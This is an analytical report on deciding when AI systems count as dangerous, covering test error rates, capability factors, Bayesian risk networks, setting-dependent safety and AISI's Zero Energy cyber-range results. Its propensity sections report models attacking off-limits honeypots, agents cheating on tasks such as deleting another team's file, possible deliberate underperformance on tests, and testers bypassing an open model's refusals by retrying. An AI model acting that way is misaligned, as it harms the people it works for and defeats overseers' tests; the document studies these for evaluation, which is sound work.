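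The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so an evaluator who measures ability and propensity on logarithmic scales can add them instead of multiplying them. Halving the propensity exactly offsets doubling the ability.

A realistic boundary probably combines both shapes. OpenAI lists two ways in which a model with advanced hacking skills could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions that nobody asked for. Let $h_k$ be the average loss from one harmful act in domain $k$, $u_k$ the expected number of such acts by malicious users, and $v_k$ the expected number that the system commits on its own. Then

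$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k h_k\,(u_k + v_k).$$

Better refusals lower $u_k$ but may not change $v_k$. An evaluator who measures only ability learns something about $h_k$ but not about the other two factors.

### When any one alarm is enough

Suppose a developer tests a system in five domains and holds it back if any test raises an alarm. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the errors are independent. A system that is harmless in every domain passes all five tests with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%, so the developer holds back 23% of harmless systems.

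Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a rate of $1 - 0.95^{1/5}$, or about 1%, on each test. On the test that Kaivanto and Steel used for their ROC curve, where the two groups average 0 and 2, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers the hit rate from 64% to 38%. The one test that could properly detect a system dangerous in only one domain would therefore usually miss it, but a system dangerous in all five would still raise at least one alarm about 90% of the time.

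Whether the stricter cutoffs are worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm in biology leads only to filters on biology questions, a false alarm only adds unneeded filters, and the number of other tests is irrelevant. If one alarm stops the whole release, a false alarm from any of the five tests stops it needlessly, so the number of tests matters.

The any-one rule can also be too lenient. Suppose the expected loss from releasing a system is 0.3 in each of the five domains. The system stays below a line of 1 in every domain, but its total expected loss is 1.5, so the judge should hold it back. Lowering each line to 0.2 would stop this system, but it would also stop one with an expected loss of 0.25 in biology and none elsewhere, which the judge should release. To get both decisions right, the judge has to add up the losses and compare the total with 1.

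The total of 1.5 doesn't depend on whether the dangers tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The error rates, however, depend on how much the tests' mistakes overlap. If the five tests always made the same mistakes, the overall false-alarm rate would be 5% instead of 23%. If no harmless system ever set off more than one alarm, it would be 25%. If the scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of tests, it would be about 12%. A rate of 1% for each test therefore keeps the overall rate at or below 5% whatever the correlation, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests tend to err together.

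Correlated errors make a dangerous system more likely to pass every test. Suppose a system is dangerous in all five domains and each test has a 64% chance of detecting the danger. If the errors are independent, the system passes all five tests only 0.6% of the time. If the tests always miss together, it passes them all 36% of the time. This could happen if the evaluators set up the model badly or if it deliberately underperformed throughout, and five passes would then be little more reassuring than one.

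### General recognition theory

These calculations depend on what is correlated. Two abilities can be correlated across many systems even if the errors in the tests for them are unrelated. The psychologists Ashby and Townsend introduced general recognition theory in 1986. It extends signal detection theory to evidence with several dimensions, and it distinguishes correlation between abilities from correlation between test errors.

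Each look at a stimulus produces a point in a plane or a higher-dimensional space, instead of a single number. Because perception is noisy, repeated looks at the same stimulus produce a cloud of points. The observer divides the space into regions, one for each response, and there are infinitely many ways to divide a plane, compared with the few sensible ways to divide a line in two.

A typical experiment combines two levels of one feature with two levels of another. *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*, a tutorial, uses faces that differ in gender and emotional expression. For AI, the features could be ability in biology and ability in cyberattack, each high or low, and the point would be a pair of test scores. The theory defines three conditions:

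- *Perceptual independence* concerns a single stimulus. It holds if the perceived value on one dimension is statistically independent of the perceived value on the other, so that the joint density is $f(x, y) = g(x)\,h(y)$. In the tutorial's example of a failure, the more female a particular face looks on a given occasion, the sadder it tends to look. For one AI system tested repeatedly, the condition fails if a faulty setup lowers both scores on the same day.
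- *Perceptual separability* compares different stimuli. It holds if changing one feature leaves the distribution of perceived values on the other unchanged. A biology test would violate it if the tasks required programming, because a system that was better at coding would then score higher without knowing any more biology.
- *Decisional separability* concerns the judge. It holds if the cutoff on one dimension is the same whatever the value on the other, which makes the borders between responses parallel to the axes.

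The 23% figure requires perceptual independence, because it is correct only if a harmless system's errors on the five tests are unrelated. The tests also need perceptual separability if the false-alarm rate in one domain is to stay at 5% regardless of what the system can do in the others.

Of the three shapes, only the any-one rule has decisional separability. That makes it easy to explain and audit, but an ideal judge often wouldn't use it, even with independent and separable tests. Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous in biology and 10% in cyberattack, including 5% in both. The developer can hold back a system's biology skills separately, with the same net losses as in the two-way example, 5.9 and −1. If the developer knows nothing about the system's danger in cyberattack, the evidence cutoff for biology is a likelihood ratio of 1.53. If it learns that the system is dangerous in cyberattack,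 the chance that the system is also dangerous in biology rises to 50%, and the cutoff falls to 0.17. If it learns that the system is safe in cyberattack, the cutoff rises to 2.9.

### Would a single scale do?

If abilities were correlated closely enough, one scale would be nearly as good as a list of separate ones. There is considerable evidence that they are correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed scores from a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It covered 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two, and twelve benchmarks of academic knowledge, coding and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single weighted combination of the twelve scores accounted for 79% of the variation.

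Other studies found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Those scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so the two results overlap. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a borderline second one. Models score high on the second if they are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics.

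Part of this pattern comes from progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no drop. A developer deciding about a new model usually compares it with other recent models, so the correlations in the full sample may overstate how well one ability predicts another.

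Zhu also tested whether one number was enough to predict a score left out of the analysis. For the four benchmarks of professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The small advantage of three factors held up with the best-fitting methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Using one number therefore loses a little information about abilities.

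The lost part may matter more for judging danger than its size suggests, because danger usually depends on the extremes. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.79, a system in the top tenth on one has only about a 55% chance of being in the top tenth on the other. These benchmarks also measure general skills, so a strong general factor is only indirect evidence about the ability to make a pathogen.

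Propensities are a bigger problem for a single scale. OpenAI reported that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment with *honeypots*, decoy targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test of office work, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just refused one of its actions.

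Astra would therefore rank as more dangerous on a scale of hacking ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale based on the honeypot tests. OpenAI designed those tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had put special effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions, so Astra's results may be better than they would be for other kinds of misbehavior. The models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 56% rate doesn't apply to normal use.

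If a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. Under the product rule, a rate of 3% would be as dangerous as one of 56% if each attempt did about 19 times as much damage. It is hard to say whether the gap in ability between the two models is that large.

Gray Swan, a security company, released broader results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

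| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order doesn't match a ranking by ability. Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index in November, but it cheated about five times as often. This difference could be partly chance, since the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rate as Fable, the range was 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be explained by chance.

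Several of the strongest models are among those that cheat least, so there is still a loose relationship between capability and cheating. But this makes a single scale of danger work less well, because capability, which increases danger, rises as cheating falls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend either way when it examined cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the institute suggests that training methods substantially affect the rate. It also points out that the same rate of cheating could do more damage in a more capable model, which is the reasoning behind the product rule.

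The evidence is mixed on whether one number could summarize all the propensities. Among three models with results on Gray Swan's front page for cheating and for resisting requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on all three measures, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Faisal also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But Faisal reports that the order changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test.

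### Bayesian networks

A list of abilities and propensities still has to lead to a decision. One way to combine them is to estimate the probability that a system will cross a *risk threshold*, a stated amount of harm that society considers intolerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they influence one another.

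Each quantity is a node with a set of possible values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. A node with no incoming arrows has a prior probability for each value. Every other node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Given evidence about one node, we can use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others.

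A small invented network has nodes for the system's hacking ability, its propensity to act without permission, and whether it crosses the risk threshold within a year. Ability has a 20% chance of being high, propensity has a 10% chance of being high, and the two are independent.

| Ability | Propensity | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 30% |
| High | Low | 2% |
| Low | High | 1% |
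| Low | Low | 0.1% |

Averaging over the four rows gives a 1.1% chance of crossing the threshold before any tests. If a test then establishes that the system's ability is high, that chance rises to 4.8%. Suppose the system next passes a honeypot test, which 95% of low-propensity systems pass but only 20% of high-propensity systems do. The chance that its propensity is high falls from 10% to 2.3%, and the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 2.6%. If the highest tolerable chance were 3%, the system would be over the limit after the first test and under it again after the second.

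The table can represent any of the three shapes, and many others. Engineers have long used a simpler diagram called a *fault tree*, in which an OR gate applies the any-one rule and an AND gate requires several conditions at once. Jackson and colleagues argue that fault trees are too rigid for risks that keep changing. A Bayesian network can also represent the correlated errors discussed above. For example, a node for whether the system underperforms on purpose could have arrows to every test result, so five passes would no longer count as five independent pieces of evidence.

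The numbers can come from benchmarks, red-teaming, records of past attacks and expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as data from imaginary cases, with more cases the more confident the expert is. If an expert estimates that 10% of attacks of some kind succeed, and the estimate is given a weight of 20 cases, it counts as 2 successes in 20 attacks. If real records then show 5 successes in 30 attacks, the combined estimate is 7 in 50, or 14%.

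This becomes difficult in larger networks. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. In their later review of open problems, Jackson and colleagues say that these networks are limited both by computation and by the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts. To keep networks manageable, people often reduce each node to success or failure, which makes every node a two-way classification again.

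There is also little data on attacks that use AI, and some of it comes from security companies that may overstate threats to attract customers. Someone has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers, since new kinds of attack may require new nodes. And a network can't determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

Checking the final probability is even harder, because there is no record of which systems did and didn't cross such a threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network's outputs match red-teaming results and whether it would have predicted known incidents. One incident they propose is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A network that passed these checks could still be badly wrong about disasters much larger than those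 incidents.

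## Danger that depends on the setting

The harm an AI system causes depends on the system, but also on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how well its targets can defend themselves. The report so far has treated danger as a property of the system alone, whether described by one number or several.

People who call an AI system dangerous may be judging any of three things. The first is the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it is able to do. The second is a working system, in which the weights run with tools and safeguards. The third is that system once certain people have access to it, in a world with certain defenses. Jackson and colleagues model the risks of whole systems, including their tools and interfaces. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what an advanced model can do depends on how people prompt it and what other software it connects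 to, and that most organizations don't list possible misuses systematically.

### One model, four settings

A separate invented case, in dollars this time, shows how much the setting matters. Suppose criminals try to use a model for cyberattacks $N$ times a year. Each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability $g$, the resulting attack succeeds with probability $s$, and a successful attack does harm $H$. Then

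$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times g \times s \times H.$$

Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an established cybersecurity method that divides risk in much the same way, into the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss.

The table assumes 100 attempts a year and $10 million of harm from each successful attack. The weights are the same in every row.

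| Setting | Gets past safeguards | Attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, ordinary defenses | 1% | 10% | $1 million |
| No safeguards, ordinary defenses | 100% | 10% | $100 million |
| No safeguards, strong defenses | 100% | 1% | $10 million |
| Safeguards, strong defenses | 1% | 1% | $0.1 million |

If holding the model back would cost its honest users $20 million a year, the net loss is positive only in the second row. "This model is dangerous" is therefore true in that row and false in the other three. The sentence is neither true nor false without a setting, just as "it is raining" is neither without a place and time.

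When danger depends on the setting, even a judge who knew everything about a system's weights couldn't say whether it was dangerous until someone specified the setting. More testing can't remove that dependence. The problem in earlier sections was different, because there the system had a definite state that the judge couldn't see.

### Is safety a property of a model?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI Snake Oil, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at a model alone. The essay is mainly about misuse. Its central example is phishing, in which a scammer's email persuades someone to click a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful part is on the linked page, which is never part of the model's input.

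A scammer's request for such an email can therefore look exactly like a marketing department's. In signal detection terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so no evidence cutoff can separate the two. A model that refused 90% of the scammers would also refuse 90% of the marketers.

Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about biology and disinformation. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still summarize true news stories for someone who wanted to present them misleadingly. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

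They make exceptions for content that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as images of child sexual abuse. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. After a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, they reclassified these images as an example of their rule. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is often worthwhile, because honest users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any emails. This follows from the Bayes rule, since the decision depends only on the base rate and the losses when the likelihood ratio is 1.

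They propose putting most defenses outside the model. Email scanners can check links, and a company that runs a model can review an account's whole history. That history may include hundreds of requests, which together can reveal far more than any one of them. If a criminal were only 5% more likely than an honest user to make each request, and the requests were independent, 100 of them would give a likelihood ratio of about 131.

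Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how a developer deploys it, and that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought. O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that rule out measures either inside or outside the model.

The two positions are closer than their titles make them sound. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless, and O'Keefe accepts that some measures belong outside the model. In the invented case, training a model to refuse criminals lowers $g$ and making it a worse hacker lowers $s$. Both changes to the model reduce the loss, though neither determines how large it is. The phishing example is also unusually favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Someone who asks a model to break into a particular company's network reveals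 much more than someone who asks for an email, so the model has some evidence to use in that case.

Comparisons between models can also survive a change of setting when verdicts don't. If one model's attacks succeed half as often as another's and everything else about the two is the same, it causes half the loss in every row of the table. "Less dangerous than" can then be a property of the models even though "dangerous" isn't. But the order can reverse if the models differ in two respects, as in this example with ordinary defenses:

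| Model | Gets past safeguards | Attack succeeds | Loss with safeguards | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, refuses well | 1% | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Less skilled, refuses badly | 20% | 1% | $2 million | $10 million |

The skilled model is the safer of the two as long as its safeguards stay in place, but far more dangerous if they don't.

### When anyone can download the weights

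A developer who publishes a model's weights no longer chooses the setting in which the model is used. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the developer can't monitor or ban users, and can't withdraw the model because other people have copies. The published model may be trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often remove that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with published weights, occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, and the testers got around this by trying again a few times.

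The defenses that still work are outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and they make the difference between $100 million and $10 million in the table. But the developer's last chance to reduce the harm comes before publication and involves the weights themselves, for example by leaving out a skill, which supports O'Keefe.

On balance, a published model's danger depends least on its setting. Any criminal can avoid the safeguards, so the main thing that can vary is the state of the world's defenses.

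Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it may make little difference to safety whether a developer publishes a model or keeps control of it. The difference depends on how well the safeguards work. Publishing the weights makes the expected loss 100 times as large if the safeguards would have stopped 99% of attempts, but only doubles it if they would have stopped half. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that developers who keep control can monitor use, but say that in 2024 there was little reliable evidence of how well this worked.

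### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1950s. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes *downstream* safety, the traditional practice of assessing a product where people will use it, from *upstream* safety, which assesses a general-purpose model apart from any particular use. Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, who need to be able to turn off the robot's autonomy before they come close.

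The downstream method usually ends in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. On this approach, a safety verdict is incomplete unless it specifies the setting. McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Google DeepMind's capability thresholds. One threshold concerns a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. The copies might produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer, so the ability alone doesn't determine the harm.

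Engineers sometimes try to assess a part without knowing how others will use it. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric car's motor, because the engineers have to analyze every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor on the rear axle or one for each wheel. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They also suggest judging AI safeguards using the borrowed idea of a common failure, in which several protections fail together. Suppose the 1% in the invented case comes from two filters in a row that each let through 10% of criminal requests. If they fail independently, 1% of requests get past both. If the same trick always defeats both, 10% get past, and the expected loss is $10 million instead of $1 million.

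A developer can make an *inability* argument, which is that a model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If the argument succeeds, safety is a property of that model. But once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer needs another argument, such as that control measures will prevent the harm, and those measures are part of the setting.

### One verdict for many settings

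A developer often wants a single answer about a model that will be used in many settings. Suppose 100 companies want to run the model from the invented case for their own customers. Each would face 100 criminal attempts a year, and refusing a company would cost honest users $20 million. Eighty would keep the safeguards and operate where defenses are ordinary. Fifteen would remove the safeguards but operate where defenses are strong. Five would remove the safeguards and operate where defenses are ordinary.

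The developer could average over the settings, weighting each by how common it is. The average loss is $7.3 million per company, which is less than $20 million, so every company gets the model. It could instead judge the model by its worst plausible setting, where the loss is $100 million, so no company gets the model. The developer could also give a separate verdict for each setting and refuse only the five companies.

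| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 0 | $730 million |
| Worst plausible setting | 0 | 95 | $2,000 million |
| Separate verdicts | 0 | 0 | $330 million |

The figures that make averaging look much better than the worst case here assume that criminals stay where they are. An attempt at a company with safeguards has an expected loss of $10,000. If the same criminal moves to one of the five companies with ordinary defenses but no safeguards, the expected loss rises to $1 million. Companies with safeguards face 8,000 attempts a year. If about one in six of those attempts moved, giving the model to everyone would do more harm than giving it to no one.

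So an average requires a forecast of where attackers will go, and current patterns of use may be a poor guide. Using the worst case also seems more reasonable than it did earlier, because criminals are opponents who look for the weakest place. Jeffrey's objection that the minimax rule treats nature as an opponent therefore has less force here. Someone still has to decide which settings are plausible. If the list is too long, nearly every capable model fails, and if it omits the setting that criminals find, the rule still misses dangerous models.

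Separate verdicts have the lowest total because the table assumes that the developer can tell the companies apart. But a company that plans to remove the safeguards may lie about it. If the developer's vetting lets one of the five through and wrongly refuses eight of the 80, the total rises to $562 million. If it wrongly refuses 17 instead of eight, the total rises to $733 million, slightly more than the total for supplying everyone. Vetting is also a detection problem, with hits and false alarms, but it tests the customer instead of the model. OpenAI relied on vetting when it released Astra with limits that depended on the user. A developer cannot vet the users of a model whose weights are public.

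### The Zero Energy test

One of AISI's own tests shows how a result can support one judgment and not another. Testers often measure hacking ability on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's ranges, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range so far.

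The Zero Energy range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the older range, it had no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, one each for the company's offices, management and research. The network also had signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

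Each model began on a machine connected to the network, with no login for it. It was told only to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research systems.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

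An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, on a range that AISI had spent five months building. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

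That rate belongs to a very particular setting:

- AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect public use.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines but no defenders, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- A mistake in a router's setup let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, so they in effect started with a foothold.
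- AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

Outside the test, an attacker would have to gain a foothold, take over the network and avoid being stopped. Suppose gaining a foothold has a 20% chance and defenders stop half of all intrusions. A model that always managed the takeover would then succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as with ordinary defenses in the invented case. If defenders stopped 95% of intrusions, it would succeed 1% of the time. The Zero Energy result is evidence about the takeover, but it provides almost no evidence about the other two probabilities.

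AISI concludes that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. This is a judgment about capability, and the evidence for it is strong. The router mistake weakens that evidence a little, since an attack that begins with a foothold isn't quite an attack from start to finish. In the next version, AISI plans to separately test models with and without a foothold.

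The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it also doesn't show that the model could escape detection, keep its access or do serious damage on a live network. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the models' performance, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

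The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust than any single rate. All three models attempted the same range, so the lack of defenders can't explain why two succeeded and one didn't. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts, so its failure isn't evidence that it is safe.

The comparison may not hold with safeguards on, either. If OpenAI's reported refusal rates held in real use, the first Astra would let through only about a fifth as many harmful requests as Sol, so it would cause less harm unless its attacks succeeded about five times as often. That might well happen on hardened networks, but probably not on weak ones that both models can break into.

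Testing without safeguards is most informative about models with published weights, because criminals will use them without safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best of these open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that lag held, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra at hacking between January and April 2027, though AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

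### Marginal risk and the passage of time

Even if the users and safeguards stay the same, how dangerous a model is depends on when it is released. Suppose defenders need a year to reduce the success rate of attacks from 10% to 1%. In the invented case, publishing the weights now causes a net loss of $80 million in the first year, but publishing them a year later causes no net loss. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

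A network that was safe enough last year may not be now, even if nobody has changed it, because defenses don't always improve faster than attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In the same article, the head of the NCSC warns that attackers can now find and exploit old flaws on a scale that was once unimaginable. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that another NCSC official argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. After the Zero Energy test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations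 that progress in AI had changed their risks.

The harm from releasing a model also depends on what else criminals could use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. In 2024, they and their collaborators found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding about software flaws is too old to apply to models like Astra.

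Looking only for new abilities can easily lead to underestimating marginal risk. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attackers gained speed, scale and lower cost. In the invented case, tripling the number of attempts triples the loss even if $s$ stays the same. Lower costs could easily increase the number of attempts that much. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

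Marginal risk is the right quantity for a developer who can't influence anyone else, because net loss already compares releasing a model with holding it back. The comparison has to count the marginal benefit as well as the marginal harm. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate of attacks by one percentage point, which adds $10 million to the yearly loss. If honest users gain $20 million from all ten models together, each release adds only about $2 million in benefits and does more harm than good. Comparing the $10 million loss from one release with the full $20 million would make that release look acceptable.

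Marginal risk also depends on what rivals release. If two developers publish equally capable models on the same day, each can correctly say that criminals would have had the other model anyway. The marginal risk of each release is then close to zero, although the two together cause a loss of $100 million a year. A regulator able to stop both releases would have to count the whole loss.

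## Where to draw the line

When the only choice is between releasing a system and holding it back, the danger boundary belongs where net loss is zero. The boundary therefore depends on both how much harm the system could do and what would be lost by holding it back.

In the running example, releasing a moderate system has a loss of 2. If holding it back has a loss of 1, the net loss of releasing it is 1, so the system counts as dangerous. If users have no good older system to fall back on, and holding it back therefore has a loss of 3, the net loss is −1 and the same system counts as safe. Severe systems count as dangerous in both cases, with net losses of 99 and 97.

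The boundary, like the evidence cutoff, depends on whose losses count. If holding back has a loss of 1, a regulator that counts all the harm would judge a moderate system dangerous, but the same system is exactly at the boundary for a company that counts only half.

Small changes in cost rarely matter in this example because the invented systems come in three kinds with gaps between them. Any cost between 2 and 100 places the boundary between the moderate and severe systems. If systems were spread evenly along the scale, almost every change in cost would move some of them across the boundary. It is worth checking whether real systems have a natural gap, because people would then not have to agree on the exact cost.

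### What else moves with the boundary

Moving the boundary changes the base rate, the likelihood ratios and the error rates. The table shows the effect of reclassifying moderate systems from dangerous to safe in the running example. The last three rows are for an alarm that goes off after result D.

| | Moderate counts as dangerous | Moderate counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of danger | 10% | 0.5% |
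| Likelihood ratio for result A | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Likelihood ratio for result B | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Hit rate | 33% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 12% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 27% | 3.9% |

Although the systems and tests are the same in both columns, result A switches from evidence of danger to evidence of safety because the moderate systems that often produce it are now classed as safe instead of dangerous. Result B switches from evidence of safety to evidence of danger.

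Suppose two companies use identical detectors that raise the alarm after result D. One counts moderate systems as dangerous and reports a hit rate of 33%. The other counts them as safe and reports 95%, though only 3.9% of its alarms are correct. The hit rates differ only because the companies draw the line in different places. To compare two detectors, an evaluator needs error rates for the same boundary or a separate alarm rate for each level of severity.

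### Kinds or a scale

Psychologists have spent decades on the similar question of whether conditions such as depression are distinct kinds, which a person either has or doesn't have, or the far end of a scale that everyone is on. One of them, Paul Meehl, developed a family of methods to test this, called *taxometric analysis*.

One of the methods uses three measurements that should all be higher in people who have the condition. The researcher sorts people by the first measurement, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance between the other two within each slice. Suppose there really are two kinds of people, the measurements are unrelated within each kind, and the average person with the condition scores $d_y$ higher on one measurement and $d_z$ higher on the other. If a share $p$ of a slice has the condition, the covariance in that slice is

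$$p(1-p)\,d_y\,d_z.$$

If the two kinds differ by 2 on each measurement, the covariance is 0 in a slice that contains only one kind, 0.36 where 10% have the condition, and 1 where half do. The curve therefore peaks where the two kinds mix evenly. If everyone lies on a single scale, the curve is usually much flatter.

Real curves are noisy, and skewed measurements can create a false peak. Researchers now simulate two datasets, one in which cases fall into two kinds and one in which they vary along a single scale, and match both to the real measurements in other respects. They then calculate which simulated curve is closer to the real one.

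*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 such comparisons from 183 articles. Results that favored a scale outnumbered those that favored kinds by five to one. Mental disorders were no more likely to form kinds than ordinary differences in personality. The most plausible candidates for real kinds included autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

They also looked at 185 older-style findings that lacked the comparison with simulated data. After allowing for differences in subject, studies that made the comparison were 4.88 times as likely to find a scale rather than separate kinds. Many of the kinds that earlier researchers reported were therefore probably artifacts of the method. Anyone who tries to identify kinds of AI system by looking at a graph should be cautious for the same reason.

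The same analysis would be difficult for AI. It needs at least 300 cases by a common rule of thumb, and AI models aren't independent cases, because a developer's models share data and training methods. Rare kinds are even harder to study, because a researcher in the running example would need about 10,000 systems to find 50 severe ones.

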